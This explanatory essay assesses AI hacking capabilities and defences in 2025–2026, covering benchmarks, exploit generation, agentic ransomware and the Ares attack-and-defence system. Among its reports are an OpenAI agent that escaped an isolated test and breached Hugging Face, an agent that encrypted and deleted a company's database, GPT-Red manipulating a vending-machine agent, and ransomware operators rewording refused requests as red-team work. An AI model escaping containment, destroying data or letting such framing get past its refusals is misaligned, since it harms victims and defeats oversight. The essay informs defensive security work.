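An agent attacking a chatbot and an agent breaking into a company both have to try something, read the result and adjust. AIRTBench shows that models could do this in 2025, at least in short runs. Solved runs averaged 19 conversation turns and failed runs 186, so models tended to succeed early or not at all. A real intrusion has many stages, and a mistake at any of them can end it.

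Crucible is also much easier than a real break-in. Each challenge is a single isolated application with a flag that the player knows is there, and no defender is trying to throw the player out. Automation did well partly because failed attempts had so few consequences. Hundreds of them against a company's login page could set off an alarm, and Mulla and colleagues recommend rate limits and monitoring for automated probing as defences. The Llama Scout test is even less like a break-in, because success meant obtaining a piece of text. Some of that text was attack code, but the paper reports only the judge's score for it and no attempt to run it.

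Attacking AI becomes a way into an organisation when the organisation connects an AI agent to something valuable. OpenAI gave GPT-Red a description of an AI agent that ran a vending machine in its office and let it practise on a simulation. GPT-Red then got the live agent to sell an expensive item for 50 cents and cancel another customer's order. The agent already had permission to do these things, so GPT-Red didn't need to exploit a flaw in conventional software. A red team could use the same approach for initial access wherever a company's AI reads outside messages and can act on them.

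For networks without such an agent, none of the three papers can confirm the founders' forecast that AI will carry out whole attacks by itself. Even in tests of conventional hacking, agents do much better on puzzles than on networks. In scores Mikhail Doroshenko compiled in June 2026, GPT-5.5 solved 96.3% of a set of professional capture-the-flag tasks within 12 tries, while Claude Opus 4.6, the leading model on a simulated industrial network, completed an average of 1.4 out of 7 steps. The comparison is rough because the models differ. Al-Kaswan, Vízner and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?*, say that agents' abilities in realistic attacks "remain poorly understood", and David Slater of the AI red-teaming company Armadin says much the same of current tests in Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026). But a poor test can underrate an agent as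 easily as overrate it. In Gray Swan's *Conducting The First Live Enterprise Comparison Between Agents and Human Professionals*, an agent called ARTEMIS worked unsupervised for ten hours in a real, hardened environment and found critical vulnerabilities.

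## How the predictions about attack and defence have held up

In an interview with Decibel, Landers and Pearce said agents would soon be able to run an attack from end to end. They also said defences would need "similarly automated responses" and that "offense drives defense". Evidence on all three claims has built up since, mostly from people with no connection to Dreadnode.

### Agents that run whole attacks

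The first claim is about what agents can do, which may differ from how criminals use them. An agent may be able to carry out a whole attack before any criminal trusts it to do so, and criminals may use agents heavily while still checking each step.

The ability of AI agents is easiest to see in exploit writing. In January 2026 the security researcher Sean Heelan published *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs*, which reported a test of two agents, one built on Claude Opus 4.5 and the other on GPT-5.2. The target was a previously unknown flaw in QuickJS, a small program that runs JavaScript, so the agents had no published exploit to copy. Heelan set them six scenarios with different protections and goals, such as opening a command line or writing a file. They produced more than 40 distinct exploits. GPT-5.2 solved all six scenarios and Opus 4.5 solved four.

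Most solutions took less than an hour. A full-length run with Opus 4.5 cost about $30, and each agent had ten runs. The hardest task took GPT-5.2 just over three hours and cost about $50, or closer to $150 including the other agents Heelan ran in parallel. QuickJS is at least ten times simpler than the JavaScript engine in a major browser. The agents got past its protections through known gaps, as human exploit writers usually do.

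Heelan concluded that the number of hackers a group employs will soon matter less than how much model output it can buy. He was more cautious about the rest of an intrusion. An agent writing an exploit works on its own copy of the target, where it can fail repeatedly and a simple program can check each attempt. But inside a victim's network, one wrong action can alert the defenders and end the attack. He suggested watching the engineering work of keeping live systems running, a lawful job with the same difficulty, since a careless agent could delete a company's main database. At the time, he knew of no company that had fully automated that job.

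Criminals' use of AI up to early 2026 is consistent with this. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), Guru, Moix and Klein studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned from Claude for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. Two-thirds had been used to develop malware, but only 54 (6.5%) had been used to move from one compromised machine to others.

The share of accounts that Anthropic rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. The team acknowledges that better detection may explain some of the increase. The rating measures how worrying the use of AI was, not whether an attack worked, and the sample includes only people Anthropic caught and whose activity it could describe in detail. Still, requests related to work inside a network became more common, while requests for phishing help fell.

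One group in the sample, which Anthropic calls GTG-1002, had already gone much further. Anthropic disclosed the group's spying campaign in November 2025, about nine months after the founders' interview probably appeared. The group set up Claude to run hacking tools itself. Claude scouted targets, broke in, moved between machines and stole data, deciding much of this as it went. Guru and colleagues say such a set-up can carry out large parts of an attack without human intervention, which is close to what the founders described.

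The security company Sysdig reported a more complete case in Clark (2026), *JADEPUFFER*. In June 2026 an agent broke into one server, reached a company's production database, encrypted part of it, deleted more and left a ransom note. After one failed login, it diagnosed the cause and issued a working fix in 31 seconds. Clark takes that speed and the running commentary in the agent's code as evidence that a model was making the decisions.

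In *Sysdig clocks first documented case of agentic ransomware*, Clark told CyberScoop that a person still chose the victim and set up the servers behind the attack. Someone had probably also obtained the database password beforehand. The agent never saved the encryption key, so the victim couldn't have recovered the data even by paying. The security company ZeroFox expected such unreliable output to produce more broken ransom demands, and had not yet seen anyone selling a ready-made kit for agent-run attacks.

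More established criminals supervised their AI more closely. The Hacker News' *Exposed Infrastructure Reveals How Ransomware Affiliates Used AI Agents to Execute Intrusions* (2026) describes how affiliates of two ransomware groups, INC and The Gentlemen, targeted about 62 organisations in an operation uncovered by the security company SOCRadar. A person wrote a prompt for each victim and reviewed every step, while commercial AI models carried out the intrusion. When a model refused, the operator reworded the request as an authorised red-team assessment. The article doesn't explain why the affiliates approved each step, but Heelan's point about mistakes in a live network would be a good reason.

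The clearest case of an attack without a human in charge happened by accident in July 2026, when an agent running OpenAI's models escaped from an isolated security test and broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Hugging Face said the breach was "driven, end to end, by an autonomous AI agent system", according to ChinaTechNews's *OpenAI autonomous AI agent escaped security test and hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Nobody had told the agent to attack Hugging Face. But in Stokel-Walker (2026), *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack*, the cybersecurity professor Alan Woodward objected to calling it "rogue", because it was cheating at a task that people had given it.

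The founders' main prediction therefore came true within about a year and a half. They were less accurate about how attackers would get in, because they had expected phishing, whereas JadePuffer's agent and the ransomware affiliates both used known flaws in systems exposed to the internet.

AI progress has also been faster than the trend predicted, at least in exploit writing. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks into one index. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, released to selected organisations in April 2026, scored about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval: 3 to 13 months).

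It is harder to say how much better the model was at finding flaws. In May, 21 major organisations reported 262% more serious vulnerabilities than their 2025 baseline, but Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in credits to the search, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with that budget.

AI models also got better at longer attacks. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, the AI Security Institute found significant progress on simulated multi-step attacks. Epoch AI reported that Mythos Preview completed the whole attack on one simulated network in 3 of 10 attempts, while every other model failed all ten. Quinn reported that the institute couldn't determine whether the model would succeed against a well-defended system, which is the kind of target red teams are usually hired to test.

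### Whether defence must be equally automatic

According to Arent's notes on their talk at the Black Hat conference in August 2026, two of Landers's colleagues at Dreadnode, Jayson Grace and Martin Wendiggensen, said that models are better at attack than defence because attack is easier to grade. An attacker's flag is either right or wrong. A defender has to find the right evidence, put it in order and recommend the right repair, and until now a person has had to judge the result, which makes training examples scarce.

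In a system called Ares, a team of AI agents breaks into a practice Windows network while another team investigates the attack from the logs. Ordinary software, not a model, extracts what the attackers verifiably did and turns it into a rubric for scoring the investigation. Attackers get no credit for just claiming to have taken over the network.

Because the attackers never take quite the same path twice, a better score might only mean an easier attack. Ares therefore records each attack and can replay its logs at the original speed, so that the team can test a changed defender on the same attack. After each round, the defender studied its mistakes and rewrote its own instructions and tools. These are its scores on attacks that the team had kept out of that process:

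| Measure | Before | After six rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Overall investigation | 54% | 72% |
| Timeline of the attack | 20% | 68% |
| Attack techniques identified | 25% | 62% |
| Traces of the intrusion identified | 45% | 65% |

The defender scored 75% overall on the attacks it had practised on, so it had learned more than the answers to particular cases. But both sets of attacks came from the same practice environment, and Arent mentions no simulated office workers. In a real company, much of the difficulty is telling an intruder from thousands of employees doing odd but innocent things.

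The demonstration shows why the founders worried about speed. The attacker started with five network addresses and gained administrator control of the first domain in under seven minutes. A leading model could take two or three minutes per answer, so a defender would have time for only two or three in a row. The defender gained most when it began predicting the attacker's next move instead of trying to catch up.

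Ares doesn't test automatic response, however, because its defender recommends repairs but never carries them out. In the demonstration, the defender detected 91% of the attacker's actions but misclassified two thefts of login details as routine activity. Some alerts also arrived after the attack was over, too late for an automatic response to stop it.

Withers (2025) argues in *Tipping the Scales* that unreliable AI favours attackers, because they can tolerate a failed attempt more easily than a company can tolerate an autonomous defence system shutting down the company's servers. He also expects the cost of running top models to favour attackers, who can choose one weak spot while defenders have to cover everything. An investigation in Ares cost about $2.13 on average before the defender cut that by a quarter. At the lower price, investigating 10,000 alerts a day would cost a company about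 $16,000 daily. Withers says the balance is not predetermined and that AI had on the whole helped defenders up to 2025.

The experts in Johnson (2026), *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable*, had more confidence in familiar methods. Juan Andres Guerrero-Saade of the security company SentinelOne said people were using cybersecurity as an excuse for predictions of doom. Matt Hartman, formerly of the US cybersecurity agency, recommended limiting agents' permissions, monitoring them and detecting unusual behaviour. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, rejected a warning that a swarm of agents could take over the internet, because it left out how the swarm would survive or escape the police.

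These experts were mostly answering fears about AI that escapes its makers, so their arguments only partly answer the founders. Matt Tait, for example, pointed out that a leading model can't copy itself onto ordinary computers because it needs a machine like a supercomputer. But criminals don't need a copy, because they can use commercial models over the internet, as the ransomware affiliates did.

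But the attacks support the case for ordinary controls. JadePuffer's victim had exposed its database to the internet. According to Clark, the attack relied on a flaw from 2021 and a default key that had been public for years. In the Ares demonstration, the attacker found its first password in a user's description field. A company can fix such mistakes at human speed before anyone attacks, which makes the attacker's speed matter less.

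Controls don't stop everything. The ransomware affiliates' logs recorded mixed results against companies' security software. Kevin Mandia said in *Security leaders say the next two years are going to be 'insane'* (Otto, 2026) that attack agents could evade that software in under an hour, though he has an interest in saying so because his company, Armadin, builds such agents. When an intruder gets past the controls, the founders' point about speed applies. Their claim is therefore convincing for detecting and containing intruders, but much less so for defence as a whole.

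### Whether attack tools help defenders

In *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack*, Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026) make a fuller case for the founders' third claim. They argue that skilled hackers are scarce, so attackers have had to save tailored attacks for valuable targets and use generic ones on everybody else. In their account, AI agents make tailored attacks cheap enough to try on thousands of small targets, even if most attempts fail.

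AI agents could make attacks profitable at much lower success rates. If an attempt costs *c* and a success brings in *V*, an attacker profits on average when the chance of success is above *c/V*. If a success is worth $10,000, a human hacker whose attempts cost $5,000 each has to succeed half the time to break even, while an agent whose attempts cost $5 each has to succeed once in 2,000 tries.

The paper then argues that safeguards inside AI models won't prevent this. Attackers can download open models and remove the safeguards, or split a harmful job into steps that look innocent. Defenders' existing tools search for flaws but are bad at predicting which ones attackers will use and how, while an attack agent can find out by trying.

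Zhuo and colleagues argue that unreliability won't necessarily stop criminals from using agents, since phishing kits were also unreliable at first and spread anyway because they were cheap. The paper came out in February 2026, and the ransomware cases later that year support this argument.

They would control attack agents more tightly than the founders' interview suggests. They want developers to test each version's abilities before deciding who may use it, and to keep attack agents inside isolated, audited practice networks. They would publicly release only defensive agents trained on the results. Ares follows this last part of the plan fairly closely, and its improved defender is the best direct evidence that offence can improve defence. But Arent also says the tooling is open source. If that includes the attack agents, they could spread as CyberStrikeAI did. The Hugging Face breach is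 a problem for the plan itself, because that agent escaped an environment OpenAI had considered highly isolated.

A bigger objection is that knowing about a flaw doesn't fix it. Alex Stamos, the security chief at Corridor, told Otto that AI developers knew of thousands of flaws that they lacked the capacity to check or patch. Mandia expected "a perfect storm for offense over the next year or two". Both men work for security companies, but Morgan Adamski, a former executive director of US Cyber Command, joined them in the warning. When both sides can find flaws quickly, whoever acts first has the advantage, and an attacker doesn't have to test a patch or wait for permission to install it.

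Attack tools can ease this problem by showing which flaws to fix first. Epoch AI found that Mythos Preview's main advantages in finding flaws were probably fewer false alarms and better judgement of severity. The model can write an exploit to check whether a flaw is real, which saves people a lot of time. Cloudflare and Palo Alto Networks also reported that it could combine minor flaws into a serious attack, which helped them decide what minor flaws deserved attention.

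Flaws may also become scarcer in well-maintained software. The maintainers of curl, a widely used and heavily checked code library, had used several AI scanners before they tried Mythos Preview, which found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms. One project can't establish a general rule, but this result is what one would expect if repeated searching and fixing reduced the number of flaws.

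Offence drives defence where someone can make the repairs. JadePuffer's victim hadn't fixed a five-year-old flaw, so finding new flaws faster wouldn't have helped it. The founders' saying leaves out the cost and delay of repair, which both matter more when attacks are cheaper.

### Security testing as a job

At the DEF CON hacker conference in August 2026, three staff from the testing company Bishop Fox talked with Matt Bryant, a member of OpenAI's red team, about how testers' work is already changing. Bishop Fox's *Live From DEF CON at RedTail* (2026) summarises the conversation.

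Bryant said that breaking in had never been the hard part for a skilled operator, and that AI saved the most time just afterwards, in working out what the operator had reached. Someone looking for a company's main database used to trace it through perhaps a hundred code repositories, and can now ask a model in plain English. Landers and Pearce tried to automate an earlier form of this clerical work in 2019. Bryant also said that the time between a flaw being announced and someone having a working exploit was falling sharply, while many companies still took days to approve a patch.

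The panel insisted that people still make the decisions, and that every headline about AI hacking something is really about a person who used AI to do it. That is a fair description of the ransomware cases, where people chose the victims, but it doesn't fit the Hugging Face breach a few weeks earlier.

Mandia sees much less of a future for the human red-teamer typing commands, which he called "a joke" compared with what agents can do. Palo Alto Networks said that leading models had done the equivalent of a year's penetration testing in under three weeks. Neither is a neutral judge, nor is Bishop Fox, whose consultants test systems for a living.

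The panel worried most about beginners. Junior penetration testers do the simpler work that AI can most easily take over, and many of them learn enough from it to become red-teamers. If companies stop hiring juniors to save money, they will later run short of experts. This is a forecast by people who know the trade, and the panel gave no employment figures to show that it is happening.

As a remedy, it suggested recruiting people who already understand infrastructure, such as network engineers and system administrators. One of the panellists, John Untz, came to security from military ground radio. These recruits would know how a network runs, but they would still need practice at attacking one, such as Landers's malware courses offered.
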